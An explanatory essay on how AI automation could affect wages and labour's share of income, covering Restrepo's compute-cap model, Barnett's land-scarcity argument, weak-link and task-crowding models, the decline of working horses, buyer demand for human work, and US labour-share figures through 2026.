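At first, the economy uses all its compute for farming, where each unit replaces the most work. By the time there are 100 units, everyone has moved to repairs. More farm work then makes each repair more valuable, so the wage rises. At 400 units, the wage reaches 2 baskets, which is what 4 units of compute can produce on the farm. If AI can do repairs, it is now worth using for them, and the wage stays at 2.

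As long as only people can do repairs, their wage keeps rising to 10 baskets. Once AI can do repairs too, the wage drops to 2 baskets. At the same time, output jumps from 2,000 baskets to 5,200, and the labour share falls from 50% to about 4%.

Both routes end at a wage of 2 baskets, twice what people earned without AI, so Restrepo's proof holds in both. But the workers in the right-hand column lose four fifths of their pay. A household that took out a mortgage when it earned 10 baskets would not be much reassured to know that it still earns more than people did before computers.

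With many tasks and skills, wages follow a less regular path. When compute is the limit, Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily, although a group's pay can fall for a while as AI takes over one of its tasks. When algorithms are the limit, people can suddenly lose income as AI learns one task after another, and workers always take a pay cut when it learns their last remaining task. In his conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo suggests that the path could be smoother if very valuable uses of AI, such as science, take up so much compute that little is left to replace workers elsewhere.

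Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the algorithm-limited transition, and points to construction workers on data-centre projects, who earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. That fits the model, in which people whose work AI cannot yet do earn a temporary premium. But any building boom raises builders' pay, so their higher pay is weak evidence that algorithms are the limit. Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of capable AI to limit automation in some tasks and the cost of compute to limit it in others.

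### Doubts about compute and demand

Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, but Thompson and colleagues question whether it will. They show that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and argue that chips are approaching physical limits. Better algorithms have so far helped make up for this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have limits too, and without further gains in efficiency, companies would have to double their spending to double their compute.

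If compute stays expensive, the cap on wages can be too high to matter. An AI system that needs $300 of compute to do an hour of someone's work puts little pressure on that person's wage if they earn $30 an hour. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people for those tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But their microprocessor figures end in 2018, and the capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown very quickly since then. Their argument better supports the view that the cap will take longer to matter than the view that it never will.

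They also doubt that compute can replace people in everything. Spectators watch athletes partly because they care about human struggle and achievement, which more compute does not supply. Growth could continue anyway, since output can keep expanding as long as AI does enough kinds of work. But where no amount of compute is an acceptable substitute, no replacement cost caps the wage. Pay for such work then depends on demand, and Thompson and colleagues point out that demand changes as people get richer. Richer people buy relatively more healthcare, education and entertainment, for example, whereas constant returns to scale imply that people want more of everything in the same proportions.

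### If workers keep getting cheaper to replace

In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. There is little sign of that so far. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the compute needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. Zhu shows that if the compute needed to replace a worker keeps falling and the price of compute stays the same, the cap on wages falls toward zero. If the compute needed halved every year, a cap of $2 an hour would fall to about a fifth of a cent after ten years.

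But the price of compute may change. If AI needs half as much compute for every kind of work, A doubles while CEU halves, and the wage stays the same, as the cook's income did when AI became ten times better at both tasks. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to answer people who ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. If a kilowatt-hour could do that much, its owner could charge a lot for it.

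Workers lose income when the compute needed to do their work falls faster than the compute needed for other work. In the earlier example, 50 people can only farm, 50 can only do repairs, and each task initially takes 1 unit of compute. If the compute needed for farming halves every year and the amount for repairs stays the same, farm workers' pay falls by 29% a year. After ten years, farm workers earn about 3% of their starting pay, and repairers earn 32 times theirs.

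Better technology can also raise all wages. Restrepo extends the model to let AI do scientific research, which makes both people and compute more productive. The wage is then Z × A × CEU, where Z is the level of technology. In the long run, Z's growth rate equals that of compute divided by a number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. An estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite implies that this number is about 3. If compute grew by 30% a year, technology and wages would then grow by about 10% and output by about 40%. The labour share would still tend to zero, but people would earn more and more from their work. The flat wage in the simpler model therefore depends on the assumption that technology stops improving once AI can do everything.

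Cheap robots could lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools people use. This cannot happen in Restrepo's model, which has no capital apart from compute. Benzell and Fradkin object that someone who builds a robot may be choosing not to build a computer for a person. Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy in which people and robots both need equipment. When robots become cheaper to make but equipment does not, investors build more robots, and each worker has less equipment. Wages can then fall even with constant returns to scale and no shortage of land. If equipment earns a third of income, a typical figure for capital today, each doubling in the number of robots that a given investment buys would cut wages by about 21%, unless general productivity also rose.

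To keep wages from falling in that economy, general productivity would have to rise by about 26% for every such doubling. If robots became cheaper as quickly as AI software has become more efficient, productivity would have to rise by about 26% a year. Since the Industrial Revolution, technology has made workers in developed countries about 2% more productive each year. AI that could do research might speed up productivity growth enormously, but it could also make robots even cheaper.

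## When wages could fall below the cost of living

Cheap robots can lower wages even if every input to production can grow. Barnett makes a more general case for very low wages, based on the fixed supply of land. The number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories make the hardware they run on. Each additional worker, human or machine, then has less land to work with and adds less to output. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling both the workers and their equipment less than doubles output. The same effect kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew, farmland was scarce, and technology improved too slowly to compensate.

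In those days, starvation put a floor under wages. When pay fell below what people needed to live, some died, labour became scarcer and pay rose again. Machines would remove that floor, because investors have a reason to keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Wages could then fall until they covered only a machine's upkeep. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a machine could do the same work on 10 watts, a wage that covered the machine's energy would buy only a tenth of what the person needs, even if food were as cheap as electricity. Barnett expects machines to need less energy than people for the same output, partly because people get tired.

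In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses, not model results. They account for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which few would trust AI to manage anything important.

### A thousandfold increase in workers

Barnett's argument uses a standard formula for what an economy produces. With illustrative exponents, it is:

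Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Y is output, L is the number of workers (including AI workers), K is the amount of equipment and buildings, W is the amount of land, and A is the level of productivity. The exponents are also shares of income, so workers (or the owners of AI workers) receive 60% of output, owners of equipment and buildings 30%, and landowners 10%. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output. Without land they add up to 0.9, so doubling the other two inputs on the same amount of land would less than double output.

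The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is 0.6 × Y ÷ L. The rent on a unit of land is 0.1 × Y ÷ W. If workers and equipment both grow a thousandfold, output grows by 1,000^0.9, or about 501 times. A thousand times as many workers share 60% of that output, so the wage halves. The amount of land has not changed, so the rent on each unit also rises about 501 times.

| What grows 1,000 times | Output | Wage | Land rent | Rise in A that restores the old wage |
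|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and equipment | 501 times | 50% of old level | 501 times | 2 times |
| Workers only | 63 times | 6% of old level | 63 times | 16 times |

If the original workforce was entirely human, people now make up 0.1% of workers, and their wages make up 0.06% of national income.

A fall in wages to 6% of their old level would probably not last. Each piece of equipment would earn 63 times as much as before, so investors would build more and wages would recover toward half their old level, though this could take a while. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would take years of planning and permits. A wage crash in the next 20 years would most likely come from equipment lagging behind AI, and a later crash from a shortage of land or energy.

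### Outbid for land

If wages fell by half, they would buy less than half as much of some goods. Suppose someone earns $100 a day and spends $8 of it on food and $20 on a room. Land accounts for a fifth of the cost of the food and half the cost of the room. After workers and equipment increase a thousandfold, with the average price of goods unchanged, the person earns $50 a day, the food costs $16 and the room costs $317. The room would cost even more if builders had not cut the land it uses to 3% of the original amount.

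Better technology helps less than the table suggests. If productivity doubled everywhere, the wage would return to $100, but the room would still cost $317, because land rents rise with productivity too. Productivity would have to rise about 32-fold before a day's wage bought as much housing as it used to.

Competition for land breaks the guarantee in Restrepo's model that people could withdraw from the AGI economy and live as before. For example, a village might produce $100 worth of goods a day, of which $60 goes to workers, $30 to the owners of equipment and $10 to landowners. If AI firms outside the village bid up the rent on the same amount of land to about $5,000 a day, tenants in the village would have to leave, because that rent is 50 times the value of everything the village produces. Villagers who own their land could carry on as before, although they would be far richer if they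 leased it out. Energy would cause the same problem if its supply could not grow.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which machines take over more and more tasks. When the model includes a fixed input, such as minerals, wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation and always end up no higher than the return on capital. Chips do not count as a fixed input because firms can build more chip factories, though chips may be scarce for some years.

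### How much a shortage of land would matter

Trammell finds that full automation reliably lowers wages only if returns to scale are decreasing and machines are close to perfect substitutes for people. Barnett replied that these are almost exactly the conditions in his own article. The two disagree about how likely the conditions are, or at least about what to emphasise. Trammell points out that natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, so constant returns to scale are a good approximation for an economy fairly similar to today's.

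The formula supports Trammell on average goods. For the wage to fall from $100 to $8 a day, workers and equipment would have to grow 93 billion-fold with no improvement in technology. But after only a 25-fold increase, the day's wage would be $72, and the $20 room would cost just as much. So land can determine whether people can live on their pay even when it is a small part of the economy. The formula also holds landowners' share at 10%. If firms found it hard to make do with less land, that share would grow as the economy did, and wages would fall faster.

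Better technology could still offset scarcity for a long time. If the number of workers and the amount of equipment both grew by 30% a year, productivity growth of 2.7% a year would be enough to hold wages steady. If only the number of workers grew, productivity would have to grow by 11% a year. AI that speeds up research might achieve either rate. In *What about the horses*, Tabarrok worries most that fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could replace many workers but do little to improve technology or raise total income. Tabarrok thinks this is possible but unlikely.

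Barnett agrees that wages may rise for many years after AGI, but argues that physics limits how productive an economy can become. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that wages cannot rise forever, but a poor guide to the next century, since Barnett also thinks the limits are still far away. The 2 in 3 chance of sub-subsistence wages within 100 years therefore depends on AI workers multiplying extraordinarily fast, or on progress slowing long before it reaches physical limits.

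AI could also add to the supply of land and energy. In the thousandfold example, doubling the amount of usable land would raise the wage by only 7%, but it would cut rents by almost half, and a day's wage would pay for 41% more housing. Machines may not need the same land as people, since data centres can stand in deserts where nobody farms. Barnett's bleakest scenario, by contrast, requires computers to take over land across the solar system that could otherwise grow food. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) goes further than Barnett's critics usually do and treats every input in an AGI economy as something that investment can increase. No scarce input then limits output, but the paper still predicts that wages will fall as machines accumulate.

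### Low wages and cheap goods

A low wage is less of a problem if AI makes most things cheap. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them. If AI does a job for 5% less than a person, that person loses their income and prices barely fall. If AI does it for 95% less, prices could fall so far that even a much smaller income might buy more than before.

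Rent may not fall along with other prices, however. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that automation makes cheaper and another, such as land, in fixed supply. Spending on land depends on the resources left after the economy makes the automated good. Suppose the economy has 100 units of resources, the automated good takes 40, and total rent equals the 60 left for other uses. If better machines can make as much of the automated good as people want with 10 units, people bid more for land and rent rises to 90. If people respond to the lower price by buying so much more that production takes 50 units, rent falls to 50.

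In Song's model, cheaper goods therefore make land more expensive only if people spend less on those goods in total. They may still buy more of them, as long as the quantity grows more slowly than the price falls. But its machines use no land, so the model leaves out the competition for land that Barnett worries about. With that competition, rents could rise even if total spending on cheap goods went up.

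The best-known reply to Barnett rejects his scenario as absurd. In *The future of humanity is in management*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, Roots of Progress imagines a blogger with three paying subscribers in a future of AI-made abundance. A magazine offers the blogger $3 per thousand words instead of $3 per word, and driving for a ride-hailing company pays pennies an hour because robotaxis are everywhere. Roots of Progress asks who would buy all the goods if people had no money, and expects governments to step in with a huge welfare programme before anyone starved.

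It also questions Barnett's choice to count AI as labour. If AI is capital, like a loom or a lorry, more of it should raise wages, as more capital has done throughout the industrial era. People would move up to managing teams of AI workers, and many more would start businesses.

But what AI is called does not affect wages. Looms raised wages because they still needed people to run them, and AI may not. In the reply's version of that case, AI is good enough to be a chief executive, and people act as a board of directors for the economy and live mostly on income from what they own. That is close to Barnett's view that other income could make up for low wages. The reply gives no reason to think that wages would stay high, and people with nothing to invest would still need support from the state or charity.

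### The decline of working horses

Horses are the nearest thing to a precedent for workers who could no longer earn their keep. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people to them decades ago. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of tractors on American farms grew from almost none in 1910 to more than 4.5 million in 1960, while most of the horses and mules disappeared. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. Gregory Clark, quoted alongside *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which all of these horses could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

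A horse could have a comparative advantage and still not be worth its keep. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (5 tons for one mile, say), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. If freight pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer. If the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

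Cheaper necessities did not save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Tractors, unlike the AI workers in Barnett's argument, also freed land. The cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. The history of horses is therefore evidence that a worker can become uneconomic even as food gets cheaper, but not that a shortage of land will push down wages. One likely reason horses became uneconomic is that they also needed stables, vets and much of the farmer's time, none of which the tractor made much cheaper. By 1944, American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draught animals than around 1920.

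The change took decades, partly because horses got cheaper too. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, which kept horses competitive for a while. Early tractors also could plough but not cultivate a growing crop. In 1940, tractors supplied 65% of the pulling power on American farms, but 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, so counting farms would have understated how far the replacement had gone.

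Breeders noticed much earlier. Olmstead and Rhode find that when the price of a grown horse fell by 10% relative to the cost of raising one, and stayed there, the number of colts relative to horses fell by roughly 7% to 9%. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered studs as ten years earlier. Most of the decline in horse numbers came from breeders raising fewer horses. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, though the proportion later rose to nearly half.

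Human populations do not adjust in this way, because parents don't raise children to sell them. If wages collapsed, the people would still be there and need an income. The economist Brad DeLong made the comparison in an article for the World Economic Forum (2015) and asked what would happen to people who own no property if their work, too, became worth less than the cost of supporting them.

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that people could avoid being replaced as horses were by tractors, partly because people, unlike horses, can own property. People can also vote to restrict machines or share out the income from them, and they can revolt.

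Even a little property could make a great difference. In the thousandfold example, the average person's land brings in about $17 a day before the expansion and $8,350 afterwards. Someone with a twentieth of the average holding would get $418 a day from it instead of 83 cents. Together with the $50 wage, that would cover the $317 room and everything else they used to buy. In Song's model, if people divide their spending equally between land and other uses, someone who has 1% of the land and 1% of all other purchasing power can use 1% of the land. If they had the same other purchasing power but no land, they could use only half as much.

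This protection lasts only as long as property rights do, and Barnett does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution. It is also very uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. If land ownership followed the same pattern, people in that half would each own about a tenth of the average holding, which would bring in $835 a day in this example. But that figure is an average of small homeowners and people with no land, who would earn a wage of $50 when a room costs $317.

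## Work that machines cannot do or that buyers want from people

The limits on wages that Restrepo and Barnett describe apply only if machines can replace people in all the work the economy needs. People might keep some of that work because machines can't do it, because the law requires a person, or because buyers want a person even when a machine does the work just as well. Engineers are trying to remove the technical barriers, and a parliament can repeal the legal ones. Buyers' preference for people could outlast both kinds of barrier, but it protects wages only if buyers will pay for human work.

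### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) argues that jobs can pay well even when machines do most of the tasks in them. He compares the tasks in making a product to the links of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and better engines would not have saved it. Economists call tasks linked in this way complements, because more of one makes the others more valuable. Jones is concerned with human work that production cannot do without, unlike Restrepo's supplementary work, which stays human only because the economy can grow without it.

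Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 machines. Making a basket of goods takes 20 tasks, and each task takes a day's work from either a person or a machine. Machines can do 17 of the tasks, but only people can do the other 3. The 100 workers can do those 3 tasks for about 33 baskets a day, and adding machines would not raise that limit. One more worker would add a third of a basket, while one more machine would add nothing, since about 430 are already idle. In a competitive market, the workers therefore get all the income, although machines do 17 of the 20 tasks. The workers also have a great deal of bargaining power, because production stops if they stop working.

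In reality, machines would earn something, because firms can usually make do with a little less of one task if they have more of another. But inputs tend to earn a smaller share of income as they become plentiful. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a recorded talk, Jones says the share of US output paid for computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years. Computers spread everywhere, but their share shrank because their price fell even faster. Jones suggests the same could happen to AI. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since computers needed people to tell them what to do. AI's share would stay small only if something else remained scarce, and that might be land rather than human work.

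Within a single job, the same reasoning supports Amodei's point that automating most of the work can raise pay. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones explains that this is because they do more than read scans. A self-driving car, by contrast, does everything an Uber driver is paid for. Imas adds in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the outcome depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Imas thinks people should worry much more about trucking and warehousing than they do.

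Weak links also slow the economy's growth. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The two results seem to rest on different assumptions about how easily one input can replace another. On the assumption that gives 2% for software, an unlimited supply of half the economy's inputs would double output, so the 19% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

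The long-run result for workers depends on whether people keep any of the "weak links", the tasks that limit total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate several futures using a model based on US data. Labour's share of income eventually rises to 100% if people always keep a small set of tasks, while capital's share does if machines take over all of them. Output per person is very similar in both futures for 75 years, so people could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which one was coming.

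These simulations are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% because automation may come sooner.

### Too many workers for too few tasks

Keeping an essential task is not enough to keep wages high. The table continues the example with 100 workers and gives the wage in baskets per day.

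| Machines | Tasks machines can do | Baskets per day | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 of 20 | 10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 18 of 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 55 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 19 of 20 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 105 | 0.05 | 5% |

In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 machines, where each basket takes a day of work on each of 20 tasks, automating the first 18 tasks raises wages tenfold. Automating the nineteenth then cuts the wage by 90%, although every basket still needs a day of human work. If all 100 workers did the last task, they could complete it for 100 baskets a day, but the other tasks would require 1,900 machines. Because there are only 1,000, 55 people do the last task and the other 45 do the same tasks as the machines. One more worker then adds no more output than one more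 machine, so the wage returns to what people earned before there were any machines.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, derives this result in general. If K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, each equally productive, people stop being scarce when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches:

K ÷ (K + L)

With 1,000 machines and 100 workers, the threshold is 91%, which is between 18 and 19 tasks out of 20. It is the same however essential the remaining tasks are. Even if production were impossible without those tasks, workers would stop being scarce once there were more than enough of them to do the tasks.

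The drop in the table is unusually sudden because each basket needs fixed amounts of every task. In Korinek and Suh's example, firms can substitute a little between tasks. With ten units of capital per worker, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and are down about 85% by the time the economy reaches the threshold.

Trammell disputes how low wages would go if machines became perfect substitutes for people. Economists can represent that change by adjusting the formula for output in different ways, and each gives a different wage. Trammell says Korinek agrees that there is no particular reason to prefer Korinek and Suh's method. The low point of 0.05 baskets in the table is similarly arbitrary, because it assumes that people and machines work equally fast. Trammell's objection does not affect the crowding mechanism.

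More machines can reverse the fall in wages. With 2,000 machines, all 100 workers can be kept busy on the last task, and the wage rises to a whole basket. This is why Jones and Tonetti can find that labour's share rises to 100% in the long run, while Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse along the way. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the accumulation of machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

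Korinek and Suh simulate how wages respond to different paths of automation. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. When machines take over all tasks within five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly learns a large share of tasks, but a long tail of tasks is still left to people. Wages collapse, then begin to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Most households could not live on savings until then, so even a temporary collapse would leave them dependent on someone else.

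Recovery would not help everyone if only some people could do the remaining work. Suppose only 30 of the 100 workers can do the last task. With 1,000 machines, they produce 30 baskets a day and earn one each. The other 70 earn nothing, because there are already more machines than the economy can use. Korinek and Suh likewise find that a shrinking group of highly skilled workers could earn more and more while most people's work lost its value.

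Checking machines' work is one candidate for the last task left to people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of doing work with AI will keep falling, but the cost of verifying it will not, because verification takes human time and experience. They expect people who can check AI's work, or take responsibility for it, to be scarce and well paid. They also expect this group to shrink, because AI would do the routine work through which junior staff become experts, and senior experts supply the records that train AI to replace them.

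It is uncertain whether people would still do the verification. Jones writes that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test", but Catalini and colleagues expect machines to generate hypotheses and design experiments. They also warn that firms may find it profitable to skip verification. A firm has to pay for verification only if customers, insurers or courts insist on it.

Workers who share an essential task, such as refuse collectors, may have leverage only as a group. In the economy with 1,000 machines that can do 19 tasks, output falls by a twentieth of a basket a day if one worker quits and stops entirely if all 100 do.

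### Work that the law reserves for people

Society could also reserve jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker for people, even if machines could do them as well or better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became possible.

The number of jobs left to people matters because workers crowd into them. Suppose the 1,000 machines can do all 20 tasks. A law that reserves one task for people makes no difference, because 55 workers are enough to do it and the rest still compete with machines. A law that reserves two tasks would protect workers with little loss of output, raising the wage from 0.05 baskets to 0.5 and lowering output from 55 baskets to 50.

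The law reduces output more as machines multiply. With 10,000 machines, the economy could make 505 baskets a day without the law but makes only 50 with it. Korinek and Suh find the same pattern when a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all it could have produced.

At that point, everyone could gain from a deal. The machine owners could offer each worker a whole basket a day in return for repealing the law, which would double the workers' income and leave more than 400 baskets for the owners. But after the repeal, workers would have nothing to withhold if the owners stopped paying. They could reasonably refuse the deal unless something else guaranteed the payments.

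Few real laws would require people to help produce every good, as this one does. A rule that only people may be judges protects judges, but does little for a displaced warehouse worker unless courts hire many more judges. Such rules may also be hard to keep. Korinek and Suh cite work by Korinek and Juelfs, who argue that if machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it might be hard to justify leaving many decisions to people. They also suggest that a robot could pass as a human priest by making deliberate mistakes.

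### What buyers pay for human work

Suppose a machine cuts hair for $2, and a customer would pay $15 more to have a person do it. A hairdresser can charge that customer up to $17. If the machine's price falls to 10 cents, the hairdresser can still charge up to $15.10. A preference for people can therefore keep pay up even when the machine costs almost nothing. However, if thousands of displaced workers take up hairdressing, competition could push the price far below $15.

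In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by people than for work by AI. But they didn't have to spend any money to say so, and an experiment with real money gave a different result.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI gave the instructions without human help. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plainer version, under rules that rewarded honest answers. In the main study, they offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones.

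The AI did better than people even though it gave the coding agent only one set of instructions and could not test the result, while people had three rounds to improve their games. Professional designers and other creative workers did better than amateurs, but buyers still valued their games less than the AI's. The professionals had expected their games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's, so people in creative work may overestimate how well their skills will protect them.

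The researchers told only some buyers who had designed the games, to test whether buyers cared. Buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who knew offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

This is good evidence that buyers don't pay a general premium for human-made goods, at least for cheap digital ones. It is weaker evidence about nursing, haircuts or concerts, because the buyers never met the designers. AI also wrote the code for every game, so nobody could buy one made entirely by a person.

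Buyers may prefer art made by people. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people like the same painting less, and consider it less valuable, when told that AI made it. Most of these studies measure opinions rather than purchases. The effect also depends on a trustworthy label, which buyers often don't have.

Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people tried to tell human art from AI art. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People thought their favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was similar whether a person or an AI had made the picture. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and many of them believed a person had made it.

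People tend to like a picture more when they think a person made it, but it is unclear whether the belief causes the liking or the reverse. Either way, human artists cannot earn much from this preference if buyers will pay for AI art that they mistake for human art.

Catalini and colleagues expect proof of origin to become valuable, in the form of digital records that show where something came from and are very hard to forge, which they call cryptographic provenance. But some of what buyers pay for verified human work would go to whoever runs the verification system. The records would also need to show how much of the work a person did, because a painter could copy an AI's design by hand and still produce a genuine human painting.

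In some work, buyers can see the worker, or the worker is part of what they are buying, as with the athletes Thompson and colleagues mention. Catalini and colleagues expect people to move toward work valued for status, human connection and coordination. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever even though a phone can beat the world's best player.

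### How many people could live on this demand

Chess and professional sport employ few people, because millions can watch the same players. Care, teaching and companionship take far more human time per customer. If each of 100 adults bought 4 hours of companionship a week, they would create 400 hours of work, or ten full-time jobs. Those hours could also be shared equally, so that each adult worked 4 hours a week, which would be enough to live on if hourly pay were high.

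Pay for this work depends on who has money to spend. Total wages equal total spending on human work, so labour's share of income is the fraction of all income spent on human work. Suppose machine owners receive 9,000 baskets a day, and owners and workers all spend a tenth of their income on human services. The 100 workers then earn 1,000 baskets a day in total, or 10 each. Owners pay 900 of these, and other workers pay 100.

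If the owners spend only a fiftieth of their income on human services, the workers earn 2 baskets each instead of 10. If the owners spend nothing on human services, the workers can still cut one another's hair, but they have no income to buy machine-made food with. A small share of a rich economy's spending could therefore support everyone well, but the money has to come from people with income from machines or other assets. The fewer of these people there are, the more a worker's income depends on each one's tastes.

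That dependence could grow even as wages rise. One of Trammell's formulas describes an economy in which machines can produce everything without people, but people still add something that machines do not fully replace. In its simplest form, it is:

output = (√machines + √workers)²

With 100 workers and 10,000 machines, output is 12,100 and the wage is 11. With a million machines, the wage rises to 101. But if all the workers stopped, the first economy would lose 17% of its output and the second only 2%. Workers in the second economy earn about nine times as much, but the machines' owners could do without them far more easily.

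Trammell expects that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. People could spend part of this income on one another's work, which would make their wages less dependent on a few rich customers. Their demand for human work would last only as long as they kept receiving this income.

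## What wages and labour's share of income show so far

By the most widely quoted measure, American workers now receive a smaller share of income than at any time since 1947. Economists disagree about how large the fall is, but most of it happened before AI could have caused it.

### The US labour share in 2026

The usual measure of labour's share of income comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which divides the pay and benefits of people who work in non-farm businesses by the value of what those businesses produce. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*, and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* data series shows that the share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6% lower than a year earlier,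 a drop of a little under one percentage point.

Another measure, which covers the whole economy, divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from everything the country produces. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on course to be the only year since 1929 when employees received less than half.

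The other half does not all go to the owners of capital. In the second quarter, when employees' share was slightly higher, each dollar of gross domestic income divided roughly as follows, according to DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank:

| Part of gross domestic income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
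| After-tax profits, interest and rent | Nearly 17 |
| Income of the self-employed and business partners | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | Nearly 17 |
| Sales taxes, tariffs and other taxes on production | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

When taxes and replacement costs are excluded, employees receive 68.3% of what remains, owners of capital 22.6% and the self-employed 9.1%. Employees' share by this measure was about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s, so DiSalvo and York say it has returned to about where it started.

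But that comparison leaves out the self-employed, who received about 18% of income in the late 1940s, when many more people farmed. If half of their income was pay for their own work, the labour share has fallen from about 78% then to about 73% now. If all of it was pay for their work, the share has fallen from 87% to 77%. So the Tax Foundation's own figures show a decline since the 1940s, though a smaller one than the headlines suggest.

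The BLS also has to divide self-employed income between labour and capital. It assumes that self-employed people pay themselves the average hourly wage of employees, and counts the rest as capital income. If that average is $50 and a dentist with their own practice earns $150 an hour, the BLS treats the other $100 as a return on the practice. DiSalvo and York estimate that the BLS counted less than a fifth of self-employed income as capital income in 1990 and counts about half today.

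Tariffs also lower the measured share. Suppose a firm produces $100 worth of goods a day, pays $60 in wages and keeps $40. If a tariff raises the price of those goods by $5 and the firm passes the $5 on to the government, its workers and owner receive the same as before, but wages are now 57% of $105. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes such taxes from the calculation. Labour's share still falls from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but it does not fall further between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026.

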